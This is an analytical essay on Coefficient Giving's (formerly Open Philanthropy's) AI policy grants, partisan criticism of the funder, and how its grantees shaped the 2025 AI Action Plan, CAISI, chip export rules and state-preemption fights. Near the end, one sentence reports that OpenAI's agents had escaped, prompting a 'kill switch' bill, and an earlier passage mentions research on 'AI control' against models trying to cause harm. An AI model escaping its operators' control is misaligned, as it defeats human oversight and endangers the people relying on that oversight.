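*The $43 Billion Machine* is a study by the Bull Moose Project, a group that describes itself as populist-conservative. The group's *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026) dates the study to late April 2026. The $43 billion combines $5.9 billion that the donors had already given with $37.8 billion that they had pledged. The same donors had made over $611 million in political donations, 99.8% of which went to Democrats.

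Those political donors include Moskovitz, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Reed Hastings of Netflix and Bankman-Fried, along with Anthropic's founders, board members, investors and employees. Bull Moose attributes $135 million to Moskovitz, all of it to Democrats. Other sources suggest a similar figure. The Capital Research Center counted over $74 million by 2022, and another $50.7 million in 2024 brings the total to about $125 million, or $133 million with Tuna's 2016 gifts. But $135 million is only 22% of the $611 million, most of which came from people who have no say over Open Philanthropy's grants.

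More importantly, the 99.8% figure counts people's political donations and leaves out Open Philanthropy's grants. It would be the same if the whole $165.1 million in the earlier table had gone to the Heritage Foundation and other conservative think tanks, or if all of it had gone to progressives, so it doesn't show which way the grants leaned.

The description of the figure also changed as it spread. In Buzzetti's *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, Bull Moose's president applied the same 99.8% to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees alone, which excludes Moskovitz. The New York Post then described it as a share of candidates, in a passage that Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes. The same percentage is unlikely to be correct for all three versions.

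Buzzetti also wrote that these groups had spent $6 billion "totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". But $3.9 billion of Bull Moose's total, about two thirds, consists of Coefficient Giving's grants. Some of those grants were for malaria vaccines, which count as a left-wing cause only under a very broad definition.

A Republican could fairly reply that the same man paid for both the campaigns and the think tanks, so it makes sense to judge them together. Moskovitz's $135 million and the $165.1 million in AI policy grants total $300.1 million, of which 45% went to Democratic politics and 0.3% to the one openly conservative think tank. The periods don't match exactly, and campaign donations serve a different purpose from research grants, but this is a better argument than the 99.8% figure. It explains why a Republican office might distrust a centrist think tank funded by Moskovitz.

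Bull Moose had its own policy goal and ended its summary by calling for "aggressive federal preemption". The Post article quoted the director of Build American AI, an arm of an AI industry super PAC that also wants to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Supporters of preemption had an obvious use for the study, though none of this shows that the industry paid for it.

### The articles of fall 2026

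The accusations returned in September 2026, the same week senior Trump officials began attacking effective altruism (Scribner 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). In *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, written for Fox News, Mizell (2026) called Moskovitz a "Dem megadonor" and relayed critics' claims of a coordinated campaign of AI "doomerism". Fox highlighted Coefficient Giving's plans to spend $1 billion on AI, a figure Coefficient Giving had published itself.

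Two days later, Crozier (2026) wrote about the company's allies in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Its complaint was about commercial influence, and a Democrat suspicious of large technology companies could just as easily make it. Fox and the Examiner both have conservative audiences, who are likely to be interested in stories about a Democratic billionaire, but that doesn't make their reporting wrong. The Examiner's April article drew on government records, included Buchanan's reply and stated the limits of its evidence.

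Wang's October article for the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, shows how easily this kind of investigation can go wrong. It covered an open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow down automated AI development. Page Hedley leads one of the two nonprofits that helped organize the letter and advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Wang counted this connection and Hedley's account on effective altruism's online forum as ties between the letter and the movement. But one funder supports much of this field, so almost everyone who works in it has such a tie. To show coordination, Wang would have needed something like a grant for the letter or messages about planning it.

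### Did the grants go to the left?

The critics were largely right about criminal justice. The Capital Research Center counts over $207 million in criminal justice funding from Moskovitz's organizations, including $50 million for Just Impact, a new group that took over much of the work, and $4.5 million for a group that trains progressive prosecutors. It describes even the American Conservative Union grants as a way to advance left-wing priorities. A critic who reads those grants that way will probably never accept any grant as evidence of balance.

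The claim that the funding was Democratic is wrong for AI policy, since no openly progressive US think tank seems to have received any of the money. Some progressives were also hostile to the funding, which might be surprising if it had been a gift to the left. In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, Jeff Hauser (2026), who runs the progressive watchdog Revolving Door Project, questioned whether AI safety advocates would give up any of their preferred policies to prevent the catastrophes they predict. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in the New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) described the movement as a justification for Silicon Valley's rich to hoard wealth and power.

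The critics were therefore right about Moskovitz's politics and about CSET's people in the Biden White House, mostly wrong about the policies, and wrong about where the AI grants went. They would have had a stronger case accusing Open Philanthropy of leaving conservatives out, since its staff had already confirmed that its main donor would not pay for some right-of-center advocacy. Open Philanthropy usually answers that it supports nonpartisan work, which is a fair reply to the charge of funding the left but doesn't address the exclusion of conservatives.

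## What did the funder change after Republicans took office in 2025?

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He told agencies to suspend or undo anything they had done under Biden's order that got in the way of that leadership, and he gave his advisers 180 days to write a national plan.

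The White House released the AI Action Plan on July 23. Trump signed three more orders the same day, meant to keep "woke AI" out of the federal government, speed up permits for data centers, and promote exports of American AI technology, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *Trump Administration Issues AI Action Plan and Series of AI Executive Orders* (2025). Biden had created a council of chief AI officers to coordinate how agencies governed AI. Trump's administration mainly wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, to improve their work and keep the country competitive, according to *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026). David Sacks, who co-wrote the plan, thought state laws could "smother" American innovation, according to the Revolving Door Project.

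This left Open Philanthropy in a weak position. RAND staff had worked on the order Trump revoked, and the officials its grantees knew best had left the White House. The exit funding for FAI, its only openly conservative AI grantee, would probably run out around May.

### A government relations director

Open Philanthropy had started to respond before the inauguration. In late 2024, it advertised for someone to build a government relations team, with base pay of about $303,000 and a budget for events, dinners and lobbying. It wanted someone who had worked closely with policymakers in both parties. The advertisement, *Director of Government Relations*, attributes the hire to the organization's growth and the increasing attention to its work "in policy circles".

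Much of that attention had been hostile, including the Politico investigation and Cruz's letters, so the new post was partly an answer to critics. But the post would have made sense under a Democratic president too, because Cruz would still have been in the Senate and some of the ethics complaints had come from Democrats.

Michael Brownlie took the job in March 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Michael Brownlie* lists two decades of work in Congress, most recently as chief of staff to Senator Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona. Sinema won her seat as a Democrat, became an independent in 2022 and helped negotiate several laws with Republicans, including one that subsidized chip factories. Brownlie should therefore know how to deal with Republicans, but few conservatives would consider him a fellow conservative.

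Melanie Harris followed in April as a senior policy adviser. Coefficient Giving's *Melanie Harris* mentions the White House budget office, the Defense Department and the House Armed Services Committee, but not which party she worked for.

### The grants of 2025

The size of the published grants changed much more than the recipients' politics. The table covers the US policy organizations from the earlier list that received AI funding in 2024 or 2025. It also includes a $2.5 million gift to RAND from May 2025 that the earlier list left out.

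| Organization | 2024 | 2025 (to September) |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | None clearly dated 2024 | $12,500,000 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | $3,839,944 | $11,510,081 |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | None | $8,324,325 |
| SeedAI | None | $1,610,178 |
| Carnegie Endowment | None | $443,732 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its sister organization | $6,000,000 | None |
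| Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) | $423,500 | None |
| Total | $10.3 million | $34.4 million |

The total more than tripled from 2024 to 2025, or grew about 2.7-fold if an earlier, undated gift to RAND belongs in 2024. About 95% of the 2025 money went to organizations that Open Philanthropy already funded. The only new recipient is SeedAI, whose founder once worked for a Republican congressman. It is the closest the table comes to a new right-of-center recipient. FAI's share fell from 4% to zero, and no other openly conservative or libertarian group seems to have taken its place.

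ARI and its sister organization had received two years of funding in August 2024, so neither needed a renewal yet. The lack of new ARI grants therefore doesn't show that the funder was retreating from a group whose president is a Democrat. The early 2025 grants may not reflect the change of government either, since staff may have begun work on the March grant to SeedAI before Trump took office.

The growth itself probably had little to do with party politics. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that grants for technical AI safety also more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving says its biosecurity grants more than doubled over the same period. A larger budget and faster AI progress can explain all of these increases, including the one in technical research, which Washington's change of party can't explain.

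Most of the governance money is also missing from the table. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a job advertisement from 2026, puts the AI governance team's total for 2025 at over $140 million, about four times the sum above. The team funds foreign groups, technical projects and security work too, which would account for some of the difference. In its call for governance proposals, Coefficient Giving told applicants that the money might come from Good Ventures or any of more than 20 other philanthropists. If one of the others funded a conservative think tank, Good Ventures would have no reason to list the grant. Coefficient Giving's staff could therefore have directed a good deal of money to right-leaning groups without a public record, though there is no particular sign that they did.

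The descriptions of the grants hardly changed either. In April 2025, Good Ventures described IAPS as working on standards, computing power and international governance, much as before. It filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", the same heading it had used for FAI's first grant in 2023. The description did not mention American leadership, which a funder trying to impress the new administration would probably have included.

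There are a few exceptions. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $240,597 for work on chip export controls at the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit. The 2025 gift to RAND helped pay for a new center for China studies, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. For the earlier gift, Open Philanthropy had listed only a training program and a research fund. But RAND's president decided how to spend both gifts, so the China center reflects his priorities more than the funder's. Security was also not a new subject for Open Philanthropy, which was the main funder of CSET.

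### What changed in October 2025

The funder's public statements changed more noticeably that fall. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published on October 2, appealed to other philanthropists to join the funder and argued, among other things, that more donors could help build "a more effective coalition" behind the work. More donors would make the field look less like one Democrat's project, but the funder also thought the field had far too little money.

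Two weeks later, the funder renamed its AI program from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI", partly to correct "common misconceptions", according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025). The vast majority of the grants were still for preventing catastrophes. Around the same time, Berger and the funder's president, Emily Oehlsen, published a pair of essays about progress and safety. *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety* called safety "itself a key kind of progress" and a condition for further innovation. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* added that better safety can speed up progress.

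An administration that thought safety rules would slow innovation might find this framing easier to accept than talk of risk. But the essays address the accusation of being against technology, which is separate from the accusation of being Democratic. Many Democrats in Silicon Valley make the first accusation, and a progressive group could describe its work in the same terms. The funder was also interested in progress before 2025. It had supported the Institute for Progress (IFP) since 2021, and it launched the Abundance and Growth Fund in 2025.

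Berger's announcement that Good Ventures was now open to more right-of-center AI policy work was the only one of the October changes to mention the right. Politics is the obvious explanation, since a Republican government made such grants more useful and the criticism had made their absence more embarrassing. But Good Ventures also reopened work on digital minds, which has no connection to either party, so Moskovitz and Tuna may have become more relaxed about awkward grants in general.

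The announcement was also too recent to affect the grants that Open Philanthropy (2025) listed in its November newsletter. The new AI grants went to FAR.AI, a technical research group, and to Berkeley for a test of AI hacking abilities. A year later, Coefficient Giving does not seem to have named any right-of-center think tank that benefited from the change.

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but probably not for political reasons. Both Berger's annual letter and the newsletter from Coefficient Giving (2025) attribute the change to work with more donors, and neither mentions politics. InfluenceWatch still applied the partisan label after the change.

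### Looking for advisers with different politics

In fall 2025 the funder also advertised for one or two policy advisers "from a range of political and professional backgrounds" to join an AI governance team of eleven. Coefficient Giving's *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy* lists a commitment to bipartisan approaches among the desired traits. Advisers who made grants could expect to direct $10–30 million in their first year.

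The listed goals were modest. Advisers would work for transparency about what the most advanced systems can do, security standards, tests for national security risks, and a government better able to anticipate such risks. The goals did not include licensing AI companies, which Blumenthal had proposed in 2023. Trump's own Action Plan had called for the government to test advanced models for national security risks, so the administration had already endorsed at least that goal. The funder may have chosen the goals for that reason, or because it had always thought them the most achievable.

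Coefficient Giving expected to make a job offer by early January, and two senior advisers on US AI policy joined that spring, probably as a result. Zachary Atran came in March 2026 from the office of Ted Lieu, the California Democrat. Coefficient Giving's *Zachary Atran* also lists work on a House Democratic commission on AI, on the bipartisan House task force, and for TechNet, a technology industry group. Pavan Chima joined in April. Coefficient Giving's *Pavan Chima* describes Chima as a former British diplomat who was deputy ambassador to Libya and then handled AI policy at Amazon.

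A search for a range of political backgrounds seems to have produced a Democratic congressman's aide and a man with no background in US party politics. None of the profiles of the four people hired for Washington work between March 2025 and April 2026 lists a Republican lawmaker as a former employer. These four are only part of the staff, and some of their colleagues could well be Republicans. But critics can easily cite Atran's hiring, and the funder has no equally obvious Republican to cite in response.

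The funder may still have been sincere. A Republican with five or ten years of experience in technology policy had unusually good job prospects in Washington in 2025, including in the administration. Working for an organization that Cruz had attacked by name could have damaged those prospects. Coefficient Giving offered about $184,000 to $225,000, which is good pay for a congressional aide but might not make up for the risk.

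Coefficient Giving went further in the 2026 job advertisement that gave the $140 million total. It wanted someone who could map how political coalitions form and invest in "durable cross-partisan support for AI governance". It also wanted a strategist who had run or funded issue campaigns. Its 2020 account of its AI governance priorities included no such aim.

This was a big change for Luke Muehlhauser, who still ran the funder's US AI policy work at the time. He had earlier written, in lukeprog's quick takes, that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people working for years "mostly behind-the-scenes", and he considered public argument a small part of the work. That approach suits a government that listens to experts, but is much less promising when the president has revoked the experts' main achievement. The change in strategy therefore looks like a response,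 perhaps the clearest one, to the new politics of AI. It is less clearly a response to the accusation of partisanship, because even a funder never accused of it would need Republican votes.

### Watney takes over US AI policy

On July 9, 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that Caleb Watney had become its first managing director of public policy. He oversees US AI policy, the Abundance and Growth Fund and government relations. Muehlhauser, who had helped recruit him, renamed his own team "AI Governance & International Policy". That team may still make some US grants, but the plan is for Watney to take over all of them eventually.

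The stated reason for the reorganization was to take US policy "off [Muehlhauser's] plate". This is easy to believe, since a team of about eleven had moved over $140 million in a year. Coefficient Giving did not present the change as a way to look less Democratic, and it didn't demote anybody for being too partisan. Still, it chose someone whose first jobs were on the free-market side when it could have chosen another career congressional Democrat.

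Those jobs were a graduate research fellowship at the Mercatus Center, which he held while studying for a master's in economics at George Mason University, and a technology policy fellowship at the R Street Institute. He then became director of innovation policy at the more Democratic Progressive Policy Institute, before co-founding IFP and serving as its co-chief executive. According to Coefficient Giving's *Caleb Watney*, he has run IFP's teams on emerging technology, high-skilled immigration and metascience, the study of how to organize and fund research.

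In the announcement, Watney said that building good institutions for AI takes "a rare balance of ambition and pluralism". He wanted well-vetted ideas ready for use and thoughtful people to debate the tradeoffs. "Pluralism" here doesn't have to include Republicans, because a funder could also use the word for a group of economists, engineers and lawyers who disagree on many issues but vote the same way.

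Coefficient Giving's advertisement for his new team, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, calls for support for AI governance that "survives changes in power", which is hard to achieve with only one party. It also says each new grantmaker will probably allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. Even $20 million would be about 20 times what FAI received in total, so a lack of money is no longer a plausible reason for leaving conservatives out. A lack of staff time might be, since Coefficient Giving described people as its biggest constraint earlier that year, and finding or creating a good conservative group takes more work than renewing a large grant to RAND.

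Watney's background should help Coefficient Giving most with free-market Republicans, who will know R Street and Mercatus but are the Republicans least likely to want new rules for AI companies. Populists such as Josh Hawley have been more willing to regulate and may be closer to what AI safety groups want, but many populists dislike the high-skilled immigration that IFP promotes.

The new structure has a practical advantage. The people who met Republican offices and the people who chose grants used to report to different managers, but now both report to Watney. If a Republican staffer tells him that nobody credible on the right is working on some problem, he can ask his grantmakers to address it. Critics of Moskovitz's influence may like this structure less, because it ties grantmaking more closely to lobbying.

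### What Berger says about politics

Berger gave two long interviews in 2026 and didn't discuss either party. In September, Smith asked him about the effective altruist label, and he said it had "a lot of baggage at this point". He still believed in the movement's goal, and Coefficient Giving still funded much of its infrastructure, but he pointed out that many of the staff came from outside it. Smith also raised the criticism that the funder was neglecting American democracy. Berger replied that it did spend money on the United States, but that donors gave much less attention to other countries' problems.

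He spoke more openly about regulation than a funder trying to please the Trump administration would. He said that governments would move too slowly on AI and that companies should not regulate themselves, so philanthropy could build expertise "before the government is ready to regulate". The experts it funded might later work for the regulators. This is a reasonable view of what philanthropy can do, but it is also roughly what worried Sacks and Cruz.

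The other interview was a debate with Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist, on the day Coefficient Giving announced Watney's appointment. Asterisk, a magazine that Coefficient Giving funds, published an edited transcript titled *What should we do about all this AI money?* Reich thought large-scale philanthropy was an exercise of power, and that the more donors tried to change public policy, the closer they came to being plutocrats. He wanted them to run experiments and then ask the public, through its legislators, to adopt the successful ones.

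Berger called his own starting point more "liberal", in the philosophical sense that people should be free to pursue their own idea of a good world. He also argued that donors can help those who can't vote in US elections, such as farm animals and the people who benefit from a malaria vaccine.

This is a strong defense of most of what Coefficient Giving does, but it works less well for US AI policy. Foreigners and future generations, who also can't vote in American elections, have a stake in whether AI causes a catastrophe. But American voters would have to live with the rules too, and about half of them usually support the party Moskovitz spends tens of millions of dollars to defeat. Reich's standard would require the funder to persuade those voters' representatives as well, which is roughly what Watney's team says it wants to do.

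New donors may not make that easier. In his annual letter, Berger warned that working with more of them would bring a "natural and somewhat appropriate temptation" toward caution, and he wanted to keep making odd-looking bets. A cautious committee could easily drop a bet like a grant to a conservative think tank. Many of the expected donors are also Anthropic employees, and the Bull Moose Project had already counted those employees' political donations as overwhelmingly Democratic. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But if those employees become major donors, Coefficient Giving could depend less on Moskovitz and still look just as Democratic to Republicans.

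## Did the grantees keep influence under a Republican government?

In mid-March 2025, less than two months after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, several of Open Philanthropy's largest policy grantees sent the White House advice on what to do instead. The AI Action Plan released in July included much of what they had asked for, such as federal tests of advanced AI systems for national security risks. They had much less success on chip exports and immigration.

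A think tank has influence if policy would have been different without it. Nobody can observe that directly, but there are four reasonable tests: whether officials meet the group or hire its people (access), whether its recommendations appear in official documents (adoption), whether its side wins in Congress (votes), and whether officials keep working with it after powerful people attack it (standing). A group can pass the adoption test but fail the access test if a White House copies its proposal but never meets with it. A group can also be on the winning side of a vote without having affected the result.

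A grantee's influence doesn't show how officials regard its funder. An official who uses a think tank's research may not know who paid for it, and may dislike the donor on finding out.

### What the Action Plan took from grantees

The White House science office let anyone send ideas for the plan, so submitting ideas is not evidence of access. The Institute for Progress (IFP), one of the grantees, used AI to analyze all 10,068 submissions. About 93% came from individuals, mostly as short complaints about AI and copyright, according to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations and put them in a searchable database for policymakers.

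The finished plan has 103 recommendations, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. The database has 46 times as many, so almost any recommendation in the plan was bound to resemble one that had been submitted. A match is better evidence of influence if few others proposed the idea or if the details are close. Only 194 of the submitted recommendations (4%) concerned export controls, for example, compared with 1,129 on infrastructure.

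Two grantees worded their submissions on the AI Action Plan to appeal to the administration. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wrote in its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) that it shared "the President's vision" of AI as an opportunity. In the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) submission, *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025) wrote of securing American "AI dominance".

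AI companies asked for some of the same things. OpenAI (2025) wanted a voluntary partnership with the government on testing and relief from state laws. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls and national security tests (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*). The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), the conservative think tank whose funding had ended in 2024, also sent a submission, and its *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) compares that submission with the plan.

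The table compares the main requests with the text of the plan in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of a collection of AI laws and policies.

| Request | Grantees that made it | In the plan? | Who else wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tests of advanced models for security risks | IAPS, IFP | Yes, in partnership with developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, FAI |
| Ways to check where exported chips are | IAPS, IFP | Yes, but only to "explore" them | FAI, some Republican senators |
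| Research on how models work and how to make them reliable | IAPS, IFP, CNAS | Yes, including a military research program | Many other submissions |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | CNAS | Yes, for federally funded institutions | Trump, in a May 2025 order |
| Faster permits for data centers | IFP, CNAS | Yes | FAI, much of the industry |
| Controls on Nvidia's H20 chip | IAPS, IFP | No | Some other submissions |
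| Easier immigration for AI researchers | IFP, CNAS | No | Some other submissions |

The chip location checks are probably the best evidence of influence. IAPS wanted a study of "delay-based" verification, in which a server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the message and reply can have traveled at most 3,000 kilometers in total, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. A company could use this to show that a chip sold to Malaysia had not ended up in China.

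IAPS had published a paper on location checks in April 2024, and CNAS had published one on related security features that January. Both groups had Open Philanthropy money by then. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a Senate bill to require location checks in May 2025, two months before the plan came out. FAI had also argued for them. Conservatives who worry about China might have arrived at something similar without the grantees' help, but busy officials need a worked-out proposal, and the grantees had spent more than a year on this one.

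Other ideas from the grantees also closely match the plan. IAPS wanted intelligence agencies to help the Commerce Department find smuggled chips, and the plan calls for Commerce to start a joint effort with intelligence officials. IFP had noted that agencies could speed up construction by adopting each other's "categorical exclusions", or exemptions from detailed environmental review. Under the plan, agencies are to do this for data centers where possible.

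But IFP had proposed that, in return for federal help, companies should have to protect their AI models against foreign spies. The administration adopted the deregulation without most of that condition. The plan keeps technology from hostile countries out of the new data centers and calls for stricter security standards at military and intelligence sites, but it doesn't require companies to protect their models in order to get federal help.

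The research section is closer to what AI safety groups wanted. It describes the inner workings of the most advanced systems as "poorly understood" and proposes a program on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers), robustness and "AI control". Redwood Research, one of Open Philanthropy's largest technical grantees, had popularized the term "AI control" for methods of preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. So Open Philanthropy's technical grants, as well as its policy grants, may have influenced the plan. IFP had hoped for a project on the scale of the Human Genome Project, but the plan gives no budget.

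DNA screening is a weaker case. CNAS had asked for better screening of gene synthesis, and the plan requires federally funded institutions to use suppliers that check both the order and the customer. But the Biden administration already had a screening policy, and in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise it, so the plan would probably have covered screening even without CNAS.

Most of the requests that failed had strong opponents in the Republican coalition or in business. The plan has some counterpart to five of IFP's six areas. The exception is foreign talent, which an administration elected on restricting immigration was unlikely to support. CNAS recommended regular talks with China on AI security. CSET, the funder's largest policy grantee, asked for whistleblower protections and closer monitoring of mergers in the AI industry. The plan includes none of these proposals, and instead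 directs the Federal Trade Commission to review its past cases for anything that burdens AI companies.

Several groups took some credit for the plan. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission, and FAI had a longer list of similarities. The groups could be right about the resemblance without having influenced the plan.

A recommendation adopted in a plan also still has to become a working program. Bullock (2025) welcomed the section on testing in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, but warned that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. A year later, the Wilson Center found progress on most of the recommendations, but much still to do on infrastructure, energy, procurement and exports.

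### The AI Safety Institute loses its name

The AI Safety Institute had already survived the change of administration by then. Biden's Commerce Department had set it up to evaluate advanced models, and its future was in doubt once Trump took office. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

IAPS had prepared for something like this, and both it and IFP had evidently decided that the word "safety" was not worth defending. IAPS told the White House that it would accept "restructuring, re-housing, or replacing" the institute as long as the government kept one central place for the work. IFP wanted to keep the staff and give them a clear national security mission.

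The new center's duties are close to what they had asked for. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists voluntary agreements with developers, tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assessments of foreign models, including checks for "backdoors". IAPS had wanted a primary point of contact for AI developers, and the department used nearly the same phrase.

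But OpenAI had asked for much the same thing, a single "front door" to the government, perhaps through a "reimagined" version of the institute. Companies had good commercial reasons to prefer one office of experts in Washington to a dozen offices without expertise. Both OpenAI and Anthropic favored federal testing, so it would probably have continued in some form even if the grantees had written nothing. The grantees may have contributed by reassuring officials that outside experts would accept a narrower office.

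Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group whose president is a Democrat, welcomed the change. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie described it as the same core mission under a new name, with support from both parties. This is a little too optimistic. The testing did continue, but Lutnick also complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and he told the center to oppose burdensome foreign rules, which made it an opponent of groups hoping for international safety standards.

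CAISI's agreements with developers are also voluntary, which limits the achievement. FAI, the conservative think tank that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding, wanted stricter oversight. It praised the leading companies for sharing information so far, but wrote that their capacity to omit or delay it "shouldn't even be an option". IAPS, a grantee that had just received $11.5 million, had been more satisfied with the voluntary arrangement in March.

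### The chip rule

The grantees' clearest defeats were over chips. In its last weeks, the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion rule", which would have required export licenses worldwide for certain advanced chips and put the first controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The administration argued that the rule would hold back American innovation and damage relations with other countries.

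ARI had liked the rule, which MacKenzie called "an important step forward" in *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025) had mixed feelings about broad bans but proposed fixing the system rather than scrapping it. One exception let a foreign firm buy up to 1,700 advanced chips without a license, so a smuggler with 60 shell companies could get about 100,000, as many as in the largest data centers of the time. IFP wanted to lower the limit in countries where smuggling was common and allow more chips for buyers who accepted features such as location checks.

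The administration went further than even OpenAI had publicly requested. OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's three groups of countries, but put more countries in the most trusted group and remove the limits on how much computing power those countries could buy. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed some of the pressure to American companies eager to sell abroad, and warned that the problems the rule was meant to address would return.

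The withdrawal was a limited defeat. Trump removed the newest and broadest layer of controls but kept the part that Republican security hawks cared about most. Carnegie expected the administration to keep the controls on China that dated from 2022, along with those covering parts of Central Asia and the Middle East. The Washington Examiner, however, presented the withdrawal as the end of an effort that Ben Buchanan, formerly of CSET, had helped to design.

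The H20 chip is a better test of influence, because the grantees wanted a new restriction that a very powerful company opposed. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to comply with US limits on raw computing power. IFP argued that these limits measured the wrong thing. Running a finished AI model depends heavily on how fast a chip moves data in and out of memory. The H20 moved 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the banned H100, which made it about 20% faster at running models. IFP proposed restricting data center chips that moved more than 2 terabytes per second, just above the 1.6 of the best Chinese chip.

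In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, a step IAPS and IFP had recommended a month earlier. In July it changed its mind and said it would grant the licenses. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200. CNAS researchers kept arguing that the United States should rent computing power to Chinese customers and keep the chips.

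So the grantees' argument may have helped for about three months, until Nvidia's argument won. Similarly, the Senate included Jim Banks's bill to give American buyers priority for chips in its version of the annual defense bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final text in December. The grantees did best where the large technology companies agreed with them or didn't much care.

### State laws and the Senate

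Much of the industry lost the fight to preempt state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate and tied the ban to federal broadband money. On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

ARI, an Open Philanthropy grantee, campaigned against the ban and was on the winning side, but the Republicans who decided the outcome had their own reasons for opposing it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children online and preserve her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. She had negotiated a weaker version with Cruz, then abandoned it and led the move to strike the ban. Seventeen Republican governors had signed a letter defending their states' powers. Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, populist allies of Trump who had been attacking large technology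 companies for years, also fought the ban.

None of these people needed Moskovitz's money to reach their position. ARI may have supplied arguments and helped keep Democrats united, but a Republican governor's letter would have mattered more to a wavering Republican than anything from a group led by a former Democratic congressman.

Opposition to the ban was also weaker than the 99 votes suggest. Republicans held 53 seats, so removing the ban took only four Republican votes if every Democrat voted for it. Once those four were certain, the other Republicans had little reason to defend a lost and unpopular measure, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The result therefore depended on a handful of senators, which makes it more plausible that a small group affected it, but harder to prove that any particular group did.

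The White House kept trying to curb state AI laws after the vote. Its Action Plan, published three weeks later, tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI money, though it also accepts the right of states to pass "prudent laws". FAI called this a reasonable way to discourage a patchwork of state rules, which put it closer to the administration than to ARI. A second attempt at preemption, through the defense bill, failed late in the year, giving ARI's side its second win in Congress. Trump then signed an order in December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

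Bills on AI risk attracted a few Republican sponsors too. In September 2025, Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers of the most advanced systems be required to submit them to the Energy Department for testing. The proposal went well beyond CAISI's voluntary agreements. Hawley had worked with Blumenthal on AI since 2023 and had distrusted technology companies for even longer, so it is hard to credit a grantee with persuading him.

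The funder was more closely connected to the "kill switch" bill of July 2026, having hired a former aide to the bill's Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, that spring. But the news that OpenAI's agents had escaped was probably a better argument for the bill than any a lobbyist could make. A bill's introduction is also weak evidence of influence, since it takes only one willing member.

### FAI after the money stopped

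FAI seems to have had better access to the Trump administration than any grantee that kept its funding, mainly through Dean Ball, a policy researcher. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dean Ball* lists him as a research fellow at the Mercatus Center and a nonresident senior fellow at FAI. He joined the White House science office in mid-April 2025, about a month after the submissions arrived, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025) credits him with a key role in drafting the Action Plan. He left on August 11, less than three weeks after the plan was published, and returned to FAI.

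FAI's exit grant was probably running out just as one of its fellows started work on the government's main AI policy document. Open Philanthropy could not have known this in July 2024, but the access argument for funding both sides is meant to cover this situation.

FAI deserves only some of the credit for Ball's appointment, and very little should go to Open Philanthropy's old grants. Ball had also worked at the Hoover Institution and the Manhattan Institute, both better-known think tanks on the right, and he wrote a widely read newsletter. His FAI post was a part-time affiliation, which is common among policy researchers, and nothing suggests that Open Philanthropy's grants paid for it.

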